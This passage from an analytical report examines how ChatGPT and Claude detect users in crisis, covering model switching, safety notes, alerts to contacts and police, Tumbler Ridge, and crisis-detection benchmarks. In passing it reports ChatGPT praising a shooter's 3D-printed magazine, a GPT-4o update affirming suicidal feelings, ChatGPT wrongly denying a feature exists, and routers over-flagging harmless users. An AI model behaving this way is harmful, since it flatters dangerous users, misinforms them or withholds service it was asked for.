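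Lex overstates this evidence by calling it irrefutable. One person ran the tests, the paired requests differed in both the praise and the name, and earlier messages in each conversation may also have affected the results. The examples show convincingly that harmless messages could trigger the router, but not how often this happened to other people. The switches also may not have been errors by OpenAI's standards. If the company wanted the router to catch signs of attachment to the chatbot as well as distress, an affectionate message to "Nexus" met the criterion.

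Complaints continued in November 2025, when OpenAI staff invited questions on Reddit about a new model, GPT-5.1. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments, with most of the replies sharply critical. Users reported that the router had replaced their chosen model after they complained about work, wrote romantic dialogue or described violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some neurodivergent users said they relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and unpredictable changes made this harder. One accused OpenAI of denying service to customers "who are safe and want to vent".

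Such complaints do not reliably indicate the error rate. The Decoder points out that people on that forum are unusually engaged, while most ChatGPT users never choose a model. Anyone the switch helped would probably not have noticed it, and would have had no reason to post.

The complaints show that a false flag can harm users, though much less than a police visit or a call to a parent would. It switched people to a model they hadn't chosen, in the middle of a conversation that may have mattered to them. OpenAI could easily have prevented much of the grievance by telling users when the switch happened. Letting people turn the router off, as many users wanted, is harder to defend. Many of them were trying to keep GPT-4o, and The Decoder notes that a spring 2025 update to that model had affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, before OpenAI withdrew the update. The people most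 attached to GPT-4o might well have been the first to opt out, and some of them were probably the people the router was meant for.

### Whether the trigger widened

OpenAI described what triggered its safeguards in several ways:

| Date | Stated trigger | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | "Some sensitive conversations", such as those with signs of "acute distress" | A reasoning model answers |
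| 28 September 2025 | "Sensitive and emotional topics" | A reasoning model or a specially designed GPT-5 answers |
| 3 October 2025 | "Sensitive parts of conversations", such as those with signs of acute distress | GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, answers |
| 14 May 2026 | "Acute scenarios including suicide, self-harm, and harm-to-others" | ChatGPT can use a note about the risk in later conversations |

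OpenAI probably made the router broad from the start and introduced it with its most sympathetic case. Lex and The Decoder both took Turley's statement as a move beyond acute distress, and the wording did become much broader in less than four weeks. But OpenAI had originally given acute distress as an example, not a limit, and nobody has shown that the software changed between the two statements. Lex's analysis came after users had discovered the switch, so there are no earlier results to compare it with.

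The two descriptions differ greatly in practice. About 15% of conversations with ChatGPT concern life advice, and almost half of those concern relationships, according to The Geek's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь*, a Russian summary of a *New York Times* report on internal OpenAI documents. Only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. The first two figures count conversations rather than messages, and plenty of relationship advice is unemotional, but a router that responded to every emotional topic could easily intervene a hundred times as often as one that responded only to signs of suicidal thoughts.

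The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, provides firmer evidence of widening. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 27 October 2025 the company extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. It had explained why in August, using the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have treated this as play and asked curious questions, when the person needed to hear that driving without sleep is dangerous.

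Haslam and colleagues would call this a sideways spread, to a new kind of case. It seems justified, since the sleepless driver and everyone else on the road are in real danger. OpenAI also said in August that it was exploring how to connect people with therapists before they reached an acute crisis. That would be a downward spread, to milder cases, and lowering the threshold for bringing in a professional would require much better evidence about false positives than OpenAI has published.

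### Altman's promise to relax the restrictions

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared to promise a change in the other direction. In a post on X quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said OpenAI could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools.

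Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported that Altman promised a chatbot with more personality and, from December, erotica for verified adults. He did not mention the router. The erotica drew most of the attention, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025) reported that Altman told his critics OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world".

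Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri disputed that ChatGPT was so restrictive. Sherwood News quotes him as asking, "Is that why it has been recommending kids harm and kill themselves?" Hawley and Altman could both be right, since ChatGPT can annoy many users who are well and still fail some who are in distress.

Altman's promise assumes that OpenAI can tell users with mental-health problems from those without them. Thirteen days later, the company explained in the footnote about false positives why it can't do this without errors.

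There is little sign that the router's trigger narrowed as a result. In its release note of 3 October, OpenAI had already gone back to using acute distress as its example, yet in November users were still reporting model switches over Dungeons & Dragons. The model that received these messages clearly did change. OpenAI said in the same note that GPT-5 Instant now handled them as well as the reasoning model did, so it would send them to Instant if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT.

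In December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models, a change that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes to cost-cutting. Storyboard18, an Indian news site, concluded that the safeguard for sensitive conversations was gone, and reported OpenAI's view that its newer fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could handle them. But the October note suggests that OpenAI had mostly stopped relying on reasoning models for sensitive conversations two months earlier. This is uncertain because some users in November saw a small reasoning model named on their replies.

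In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether. This ended much of the original dispute, since the router could no longer switch people away from the model they most wanted to keep.

### Notes that pass between conversations

Three months later, OpenAI introduced a safeguard that doesn't depend on switching models. Suppose the woman writes that she wants it all to stop, then two days later asks about her sleeping tablets in a new conversation. Her question looks ordinary unless ChatGPT has some record of the earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT can use these notes to calm the conversation, withhold dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative.

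OpenAI limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It keeps them for "a limited time", which it doesn't specify, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Clinicians advised on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation might matter and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct a note.

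That matters if the woman meant her job. A wrongly switched message affected one reply, but a mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond cautiously to an ordinary medical question days later, and she might never learn why. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is more worrying, because a note that is relevant but wrong is the most likely to do harm. The notes are far more limited than the lasting mental-health profiles that Marks feared Facebook would build, but they are a step in that direction.

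The argument for them is that some crises only become clear over time. OpenAI reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In long single conversations, where the gain came from better training on context, the improvements were 50% and 16%. These are the company's own tests on deliberately difficult cases, and it doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

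OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. This is mildly reassuring, but if mistaken notes are rare, they would barely change an average over ordinary conversations, even if they affected a few people badly.

In its 2026 accounts of ChatGPT, OpenAI describes relying mainly on the model that answers, which it trains to notice warning signs as a conversation develops. OpenAI has not said in its model release notes up to August 2026 whether the router still replaces a user's chosen model. If the model that answers also does the detecting, there may be no separate flag to count and no single cut-off to change, which would make threshold creep harder to document.

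Missed crises remain a problem. OpenAI says its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. But when the children's charity Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts, it failed to suggest professional or hotline support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it necessary, Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reported. The two results don't contradict each other because they use different standards.

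OpenAI has also begun testing its models on milder cases. Of the 1,215 invented conversations in its MentalHealthBench, 53.5% are non-acute, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. The benchmark grades replies and doesn't trigger anything, so it doesn't widen what counts as sensitive. Including ordinary troubles could reduce overreaction, since the scoring covers respect for people's autonomy and whether the model judges urgency correctly, which the models still have trouble doing.

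### Claude's banner

A separate classifier triggers Claude's helpline notice. Anthropic describes it as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further help might be useful. When it finds one, a banner offers the user a helpline in their country by phone, text or chat. The company ThroughLine maintains the list of helplines. The banner now also offers a short safety plan from Koko, a non-profit. Users can dismiss the banner, and ignoring it has no effect on their account.

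If the woman typed her sentence to Claude, the classifier might well display the banner. But the same model would still answer her, and if she meant her job, she could close the banner and continue. Claude's training is supposed to make it respond with care and suggest human support whether or not the banner appears, so Claude may still catch a crisis that the classifier misses.

The trigger for Claude's banner is deliberately wide. It covers possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, and Anthropic's written protocol adds people who want advice on helping someone else. A novelist writing a suicide scene and a father worried about his son may both see the banner, and neither is a false positive under this criterion. The system is designed to detect moments when resources "may be helpful", which is much easier than detecting people in danger, so Anthropic could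 truthfully report excellent precision even if most people who saw the banner were well.

It makes sense to include fiction because people sometimes write about themselves through a character, and because chatbots' replies to fiction still tend to go wrong. Transluce, a non-profit research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. A banner is a sensible way to handle such cases because it barely interrupts a novelist. It would be hard to justify using the same trigger to replace the model in the middle of her scene.

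Anthropic writes in its help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it. The page lists "emotional distress" among the topics that may bring up the banner, along with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Anthropic's earlier description of the classifier mentioned only suicide and self-harm. As with Turley's statement, outsiders can't tell whether the software's scope widened along with the wording.

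Anthropic publishes one very low error rate, but it measures Claude's refusals rather than errors in showing the banner. The company wrote harmless test messages on topics such as suicide-prevention research and counted how often its models refused to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of them, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. If Claude answered every message but a needless banner appeared beside each reply, the refusal rate would still be zero. Anthropic also tested ambiguous messages, where mistakes are most likely, but gives no separate figure for them.

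The same three models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of messages with a clear risk. In longer conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 78%. Not all of the failures are missed crises, because Anthropic also marks a model down for being overbearing. The company doesn't report what share of crises the classifier misses, or what share of banners go to people who don't need them.

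Once the banner has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours, which spares the novelist an interruption with every paragraph. But someone who dismisses it while merely sad, and is in real danger an hour later, has to rely on Claude's own reply. Common Sense Media (2026) offers some reassurance about those replies. Its testers found that Claude offered crisis resources when they signalled self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

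## Alerts to parents, chosen contacts and police

A helpline banner or a change of model involves only the user and the company. In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that if its software detected a ChatGPT user planning to harm someone else, a small team would read the conversation and could report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for users' privacy.

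Al-Sibai was relieved by the exception, given how badly wellness checks can go, but found the privacy rationale odd from a company that had just admitted to monitoring conversations. She has a point, because a threat against a neighbour is no less private than a suicidal thought, so privacy alone can't explain why OpenAI treats them differently. A better reason is that the neighbour hasn't agreed to the risk and probably doesn't know about it, so a call to the police may be their only protection. With a suicidal user, the police would be visiting the person they hoped to protect, and the visit itself may do harm.

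The law leaves this choice to OpenAI. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* explains that the US Stored Communications Act allows a company to disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to "any person", but never requires it to. "Any person" would include the user, so OpenAI could start reporting suicidal users without a change in the law. However, its later descriptions of police referrals still mention only harm to others.

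### Alerts to parents

That autumn OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations. But according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may notify them by email, text message or push notification if the software and a human reviewer detect "possible signs of acute distress". The company shares only what parents need to know to keep the teenager safe.

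OpenAI has since added more triggers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it deactivated a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* reported that by the end of October the alerts also covered behaviour that might indicate an eating disorder. OpenAI is also working on an alert for when it temporarily pauses a teenager's account for "repeatedly discussing violence".

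Adding eating disorders and violence spreads the alerts sideways, to new kinds of case. The planned alert would also spread them downward, to milder behaviour, because a pause is a response to less serious behaviour than a deactivation. A 15-year-old who writes a lot of war stories could plausibly trigger it, depending on how OpenAI defines the rule, which it hasn't explained.

Adding triggers doesn't make the alerts more reliable. In October 2026 Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when teenage accounts were used to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Parents who have linked their accounts may assume that no alert means nothing is wrong, which would make a missed crisis worse than if they had never relied on the alerts.

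### Trusted Contact, step by step

In May 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to adults with Trusted Contact, which lets users choose who will be alerted. Suppose the woman who typed "I just want it all to stop" had signed up some months earlier and named her sister as her contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes what would happen next.

The sister must be an adult, and she receives an invitation that explains her role. If she doesn't accept it within a week, the feature stays off. Once it is on, OpenAI's software looks for messages about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern. If it flags a message from the woman, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her sister, encourages her to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin the conversation.

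A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, and OpenAI tries to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers also find the case concerning, the sister receives a short email, text message or in-app notice. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks her to check in and links to advice on how to do so. It does not quote the conversation.

The warning to the user is the best part of this design. The woman in Ohio had no chance to explain herself before police arrived and took her to hospital. Here, a woman who was only talking about her job can say so in her next message, and the reviewers will presumably see it before they contact anyone. But the warning might also lead a woman in real danger to stop typing or to remove her sister as a contact, which users can do at any time. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement whether removing a contact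 cancels an alert already under review.

If the reviewers make a mistake, the woman gets a worried phone call from someone she chose. That is a mild harm, though after several false alarms her sister may respond less quickly to the next alert. Leaving out the transcript protects the woman's privacy, but it also prevents her sister from judging the danger for herself. OpenAI admits that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

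An hour is quick for a human review but slow for an emergency. It is also only a target, and OpenAI hasn't published how long reviews actually take. The company can probably meet the target only if few people sign up. It estimates that at least 1.5 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If all of them had a trusted contact and only one in ten set off a review, the "small team" would have nearly 900 cases an hour, day and night.

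### A feature few people find

Trusted Contact can't help people who don't know about it. An NPR reporter who used ChatGPT looked for the feature in September 2026. She had never seen it mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague created a new account and saw nothing about it. When they asked ChatGPT, it replied that they might be thinking of another app, and it described the feature only after the reporter insisted. They seem to have been using the voice version, where Trusted Contact doesn't yet work, so the typed version might have answered differently.

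OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It also said ChatGPT may suggest signing up when someone types about suicidal thoughts. This is late, because the contact can't receive alerts until they accept the invitation, which might not happen until the next morning. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. That seems right, and it would cost the company very little.

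The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the feature and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone very upset. Her non-profit runs support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. In focus groups earlier in 2026, members had asked for a similar feature that would let them choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. This is good evidence that some people at high risk would sign up, which Toomey doubted when he argued against an opt-in system for Facebook.

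But these people had already learned to turn to others for help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and she doubted that a chatbot could persuade them otherwise. A therapist would also help a patient choose a contact. Lockman still thought the feature worth having, but OpenAI hasn't published research on its effects, and she wants to see some before she believes that it saves lives.

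### Why ChatGPT doesn't call an ambulance

A chatbot that detects a suicidal message can't call the emergency services. A former emergency dispatcher explains in Police1, a news site for American police officers, why this would be hard to change.

Dispatchers need an address, but a chatbot company can often trace only the user's internet connection, which may lead to a hotel, an airport or a privacy service that hides the user's location. The call also has to reach the right one of thousands of local centres in the United States. If it drops, the dispatcher must be able to call back, but the user's account may have only a throwaway email address and no phone number. Software that mistakes song lyrics for a suicide note would also send police to someone's home needlessly. Malicious people already do this with false reports, known as "swatting", and an automated system would give them a new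 way to do it.

The dispatcher suggests several alternatives. Users could fill in a safety profile with their address, phone number and emergency contacts, which the chatbot would pass on with their permission. The chatbot could show a button that dials 911 and help the user prepare what to say. Emergency centres could also accept alerts from chatbots as data rather than as calls, and decide which to act on.

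The most promising suggestion is to put a crisis counsellor between the chatbot and emergency services. The chatbot would offer to connect the user and pass on a short summary, and the counsellor would decide whether anyone needed to call 911. The counsellor could ask the woman what she meant, while OpenAI's reviewers can only read what she has already typed. However, she would have to accept the offer, and some people in danger would refuse.

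Trusted Contact avoids most of these obstacles. The sister knows where the woman lives, can phone her and, if she has to call an ambulance, can tell the dispatcher far more than OpenAI could.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. According to Van Dort, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some urged the company to alert the authorities. OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. It decided that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and banned the account instead.

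On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself.

She kept using ChatGPT for most of the eight months after the ban. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on her chat history, which includes repeated conversations about building and using firearms, suicide methods and fantasies about mass shootings. When she uploaded a photograph of a high-capacity magazine she had 3D-printed, ChatGPT called it "super cute". OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found her second account only after her name became public.

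OpenAI therefore missed her twice, for different reasons. In June 2025 the software gave a warning, but people decided not to act on it. After that, nobody at OpenAI connected her new account with the old one, and a lower threshold for calling the police can't help with conversations that no reviewer sees. The ban may even have made things worse, because OpenAI could no longer monitor an account it already knew to be dangerous, while she kept using ChatGPT.

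No one knows whether a report in June would have prevented the killings. The police already knew her from earlier mental-health calls, so one more report might have changed nothing. But their familiarity with her is also a reason to report, because a conversation that looks like an ugly fantasy to a reviewer in San Francisco could look much more serious to an officer who has been to the house.

Her case also involved both self-harm and harm to others, which OpenAI's policy treats differently. Under the 2025 rules, a reviewer who looked only at her conversations about suicide would have had no grounds to call the police, although she was about to kill eight other people. This is a good reason to have the same reviewer look at both kinds of message together, but not to report every suicidal user, because very few suicidal people are a danger to anyone else.

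### The old criteria and the new

Sixteen days after the attack, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) said that in June 2025 the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning". She said its criteria were now more flexible, because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing of planned violence" but might still be dangerous, and that experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. Under these rules, she wrote, if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police.

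| Date | Stated test for telling the police | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "May refer" the case |
| February 2026 | Imminent and credible risk, even if the user mentions no target, means or timing | Would refer the Tumbler Ridge account |
| April 2026 | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with the same flexibility | "We notify law enforcement" |

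OpenAI kept the words "imminent" and "credible", but reviewers now need less evidence to conclude that they apply. Similarly, some of the medical panels that Moynihan and colleagues studied widened a diagnosis through more sensitive tests. By April OpenAI had also replaced "may refer" with a plain statement that it notifies the police, and had dropped "serious physical" before "harm". The omission could be loose drafting, or it could mean the company now reports lesser threats.

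O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least part of the change came before the killings. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new rules to the accounts it had recently banned for violence, but the letter doesn't mention any such check. A laboratory that discovered its cut-off had been too high would be expected to recheck its borderline results, and the June account was clearly borderline, since a dozen people had argued over it.

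### What Canada asked for

Solomon had summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two days before the letter. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that ministers left that meeting disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. At the ministers' request, OpenAI agreed to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. It also promised to get better at recognising banned users, direct people to local help and periodically reassess its automated thresholds. Solomon replied that he had still not seen a detailed plan, and arranged to meet Sam Altman.

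In September 2026 British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman. The province wants the company to release the chat logs and to pay for mental-health services and for rebuilding the school, which has since been demolished, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, a French news report. The case rests on a duty to warn the police that no court has applied to an AI company, as Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

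American psychotherapists can have such a duty when a patient makes a credible threat of violence. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI argued in November, in the California federal court handling the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, that it should not have to meet the same standard. The argument is reasonable because a therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI has never met its billion users. But it is harder to reconcile with the company's habit of citing its network of more than 260 physicians whenever it introduces a safety feature.

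### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, about two a day, and claimed that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. It also gave no count of mistaken referrals, so we can't tell how many led police to someone harmless. Nor can we tell how far referrals rose after the criteria changed.

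OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases as evidence. One concerned cyberstalking in Florida and is probably the case in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026), in which a man allegedly threatened to kill his former girlfriend. In the other, Brazilian police arrested a farmer, alleging that he had spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian government. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

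The farmer denies guilt, and no verdict shows whether the referral was right. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious weakness, because a violent sentence might be a plan or a line in a story that the chatbot had helped to write, and the replies are often the quickest way to tell. OpenAI's reviewers see the surrounding conversation, but their judgment can't help the farmer much if the investigators don't see that conversation too.

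A person OpenAI wrongly bans can appeal to the company. OpenAI's description of police referrals mentions no appeal process, and an appeal may be of little use by the time someone learns about a referral.

Two referrals a day is very few for a service of that size, so the threshold is probably still high. One reason to limit referrals is the burden on police. YouTube's head of UK public policy recently told the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024, that police would be "inundated" if YouTube reported all the hate speech it removed, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. Most hate speech contains no threat to a particular person, so the comparison with OpenAI is loose, but too many reports would be a problem for police in either case.

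If OpenAI sent police to just 1% of the users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, police would make about 15,000 visits a week, roughly 1,000 times its present rate of referrals for violence. This volume is the strongest argument for keeping self-harm out of the rules on police referrals, and it doesn't depend on privacy.

### Correction or creep?

The change after Tumbler Ridge is the best documented change in these systems, because OpenAI announced it, gave a reason and named a case that the old criteria had missed. The reason is a good one. People who plan violence don't always tell a chatbot whom they will attack and when, so a rule that requires those details will miss many of these people.

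But one missed case can't show that the new threshold is right. Suppose that in 2025 OpenAI banned 1,000 accounts whose conversations looked about as bad as hers, and that she was the only one who went on to kill. The new rule would have sent police to the other 999 as well. Many people would accept that to prevent a massacre, if a visit would have prevented it, but far fewer would accept 100,000 visits. The case for the change therefore depends on how many such accounts there were, which OpenAI has never published and may not know.

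The company also faces pressure mostly to make more referrals. The attack drew in ministers and led to lawsuits and months of press coverage, while a wrong referral might lead only to a complaint from a lawyer in rural Brazil. A justified correction can therefore easily lead to further steps in the same direction, each responding to a real failure.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced further measures. ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when someone seems to be "fixating" on violence, and OpenAI might temporarily pause the account of a user who did this repeatedly. Fixation is a looser idea than planning, and OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs. But ending a conversation or pausing an account is much less serious than calling the police, so the lower threshold is easier to justify. That threshold would become a problem if repeated pauses started to count as grounds for a referral.

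OpenAI could find out which of these descriptions fits by giving reviewers the accounts it banned for violence in the year before the change, without telling them what the users went on to do. The reviewers would apply the old criteria and then the new ones, and the difference would show how many more people OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria. Court and news records would show, at least roughly, how many of those people later hurt someone. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including error rates. So far it has said publicly how the new criteria would apply to one old account, a judgment it made after the killings.

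## Tests of chatbot crisis detection and what they count as an error

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often its detector misses a crisis or flags somebody who is well. Outside researchers can't see those flags, so they send invented messages to chatbots, or to similar software, and score the result. To measure both kinds of error, a test needs people in crisis, people who only sound as if they might be, and a reference standard, meaning the judgments that count as correct. Of the five tests from 2025 and 2026 discussed here, only one includes many people who are not in crisis.

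### A filter that loses points for false alarms

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a filter that the American health-technology company Verily had built from a large language model. They used other language models to write 1,800 messages, and two clinicians labelled each one. Half involved crises of nine kinds, including suicide, psychosis, abuse and eating disorders. The test counted both missed crises and needless alarms as errors. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crises, a sensitivity of 99.0%, and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 900 messages, a specificity of 99.2%.

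The test was easy, though. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, as in "I want to kill myself". The other half of the messages were about things like appointments, insurance bills and laboratory results, and none of the categories the researchers list covers grief, fiction or dark jokes. The two clinicians almost never disagreed, which also suggests that few messages were hard to classify. Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it.

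The researchers then tested the filter on 794 human-written messages, half of them showing a crisis, from a dataset on suicide and self-harm by the chip maker NVIDIA. Two clinicians, including Torous, the psychiatrist who had criticised Facebook's system, checked the labels and changed 55 of them: 29 from unsafe to safe and 26 from safe to unsafe. The filter missed 7 of the 397 crisis messages but wrongly flagged 56 of the 397 others, so its specificity fell to 85.9%.

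That fall matters a great deal when crises are rare. Nelson and colleagues projected a positive predictive value of 71.6% on their own messages if 2% of messages were crises. The same formula gives the other values here:

| Share of messages that are crises | Predictive value at the error rates on Verily's messages | Predictive value at the error rates on NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 44% |
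| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 0.05% | 6% | 0.3% |

The bottom row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT messages that contain signs of suicidal thoughts. Verily defines a crisis more broadly, so the share that meets its definition would be somewhat higher, but for a general chatbot it is surely closer to the bottom row than to the top one.

A filter can also have a high predictive value and still miss most crises. On Verily's messages, a general moderation model from OpenAI had a projected predictive value of 89.5% at the 2% base rate, better than Verily's filter, but it missed 523 of the 900 crises. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI didn't design that model to detect things like neglect, but it shows why results have to include both false alarms and missed crises.

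### When every user is in distress

The other four tests score conversations rather than single messages. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, examined VERA-MH, an open-source test of chatbot safety. They had language models play ten invented users, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians then rated each conversation. The clinicians and researchers all worked for Spring Health, a mental-health company.

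VERA-MH gives a chatbot the worst rating, "high potential for harm", for failing to recognise risk, and the middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm", for flagging risk where there is none. The chatbots had few chances to make the second error, because clinicians chose "none" in only 14% of their ratings of the invented users' suicide risk.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) includes only users in distress. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations, and the researchers tested 25 AI models on them. Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten weighted criteria. Most of the checklists were drafted by a language model and then heavily rewritten by the clinicians. The chatbot's final reply is graded on each criterion by majority vote of three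 AI models.

Two further studies focused on suicidal people. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, with general chatbots in 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The invented user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history.

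| Test | Who decides what is correct | Does a missed crisis lower the score? | Does a needless alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Two clinicians for each set of messages | Yes | Yes |
| Bentley and colleagues | Three clinicians for each conversation | Yes, to the worst rating | Yes, but only to the middle rating |
| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians' checklists, applied by three AI judges | Yes | No |
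| Liao and colleagues | One AI judge, using definitions that six experts reviewed | Yes | No |
| Nepal and colleagues | AI judges, one of which a researcher checked on 100 replies | Yes, if the chatbot stops recommending help | No |

If a company made its chatbot add a helpline number to every reply, including replies about recipes, it would probably gain points on the three tests where everybody is in distress, though it might lose a few on DistressBench for nagging. The researchers designed these tests to find missed crises, which can end in death, and that doesn't require including people who are well. This becomes a problem when a company adjusts its models to do better on such tests, because they all reward a lower threshold for flagging distress and can't show when it is too low.

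### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

The tests found that chatbots now recognise most open statements of suicidal thoughts. In Nepal and colleagues' study, all 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and they did so in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians gave a chatbot the worst score for overlooking risk in only 4 of 270 ratings. But in 144 of the 270, they gave it the worst score because it never asked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in immediate danger.

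DistressBench shows a similar gap. The median model met 82.5% of the weighted criteria for recognising distress, but only 70.3% of those for pointing the user to suitable help and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. The best model overall, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of all the criteria. It also wrote by far the longest replies, which gave it more opportunities to meet the criteria, and it fell to seventh after an adjustment for length.

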